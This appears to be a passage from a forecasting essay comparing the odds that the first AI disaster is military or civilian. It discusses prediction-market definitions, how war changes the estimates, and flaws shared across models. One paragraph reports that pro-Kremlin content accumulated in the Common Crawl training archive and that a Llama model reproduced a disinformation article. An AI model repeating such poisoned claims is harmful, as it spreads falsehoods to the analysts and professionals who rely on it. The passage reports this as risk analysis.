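A forecaster can change the definition after an event without realising it. When this happens, people usually end up arguing over whether a strike was "really" an AI disaster, having never discussed that kind of strike beforehand. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike* avoids this by listing its exclusions, including software that only recommends targets, standard image recognition and unintended targeting caused by glitches. Those exclusions cover most of the ways military AI seems likely to kill the wrong people, so a "no" on that market would be almost no evidence against the forecast, and anyone who cited it as such would have switched definitions.

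Counting intended killings as accidents inflates *m*. A common sign of this mistake is an estimate of military error that rises with the number of drones sold or soldiers killed but takes no account of wrong targets. The creator of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* told traders that an autonomous weapon killing its intended target is not an incident. The market on 1,000 deaths includes deliberate ones, so its 73% should not go into an estimate of *m*. The institute's panel may have the same problem on a smaller scale, because its forecasters expected deliberate weaponisation to be among the causes.

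War changes *m* more than almost anything else, so a forecast that stays the same when a major war begins or ends probably doesn't account for war. Suppose that *m* is 0.50 during a major war and 0.05 otherwise, and that a major war is under way a third of the time. The average is 0.20, as in the first calculation. But if *c* is 0.15, the chance that the military disaster comes first is 77% during a major war and 25% otherwise.

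If war and peace alternate every few months, the average rate still gives roughly the right answer, 57%. If each lasts for decades, someone who does not know which is coming should instead average the chances for war and peace, with a third of the weight on war, which gives 42%. This figure is lower because long periods of peace leave plenty of time for a civilian disaster, which the average rate does not reflect.

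A forecaster also needs to check which condition holds on the day of the forecast. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting*, a forecasting team's brief from mid-2026, described the war restarting after a pause. A forecast made during the pause and another made a week later could reasonably have used very different values of *m*. Estimating the probability of war separately makes such changes visible. It also helps avoid counting the same risk twice, a problem one Samotsvety forecaster noticed between estimates for AI and for war.

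Averaging can also mislead in estimates that aren't about war. Another Samotsvety forecaster went back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, and considered taking the geometric average, which would give 2%. An ordinary average would give about 10%. When an input is that uncertain, it is more honest to run the calculation at several values and report the spread than to choose one average.

The remaining mistake is to treat the military and civilian domains as independent when both use the same models. This mistake is easy to spot if the same company's model appears in the reasoning for both rates. Claude, for example, was part of Maven while companies also used it for ordinary work.

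Different companies' models can also share flaws through their training data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 pieces of English-language content from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The investigators also got one of Meta's Llama models to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. An intelligence analyst and a hospital manager could receive the same false claim from two different products.

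Suppose the total rates are still 0.20 and 0.15, but 0.05 of each comes from shared flaws that cause disasters in both domains at about the same time. The rate of purely military disasters is then 0.15, of purely civilian ones 0.10, and of joint ones 0.05. A purely military disaster comes first 50% of the time, a purely civilian one 33%, and a joint one 17%. In a joint disaster, investigators would probably trace the civilian deaths to AI sooner than the military ones, so shared flaws would make the first recognised disaster more likely to be civilian.

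Shared models could also prevent some military disasters. Even if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, civilians will often use new models first. If a hospital discovers a dangerous flaw in the first week, an army could fix it before anyone uses the model to choose targets. But that only works if the hospital reports the flaw and the army is willing to delay using the model.
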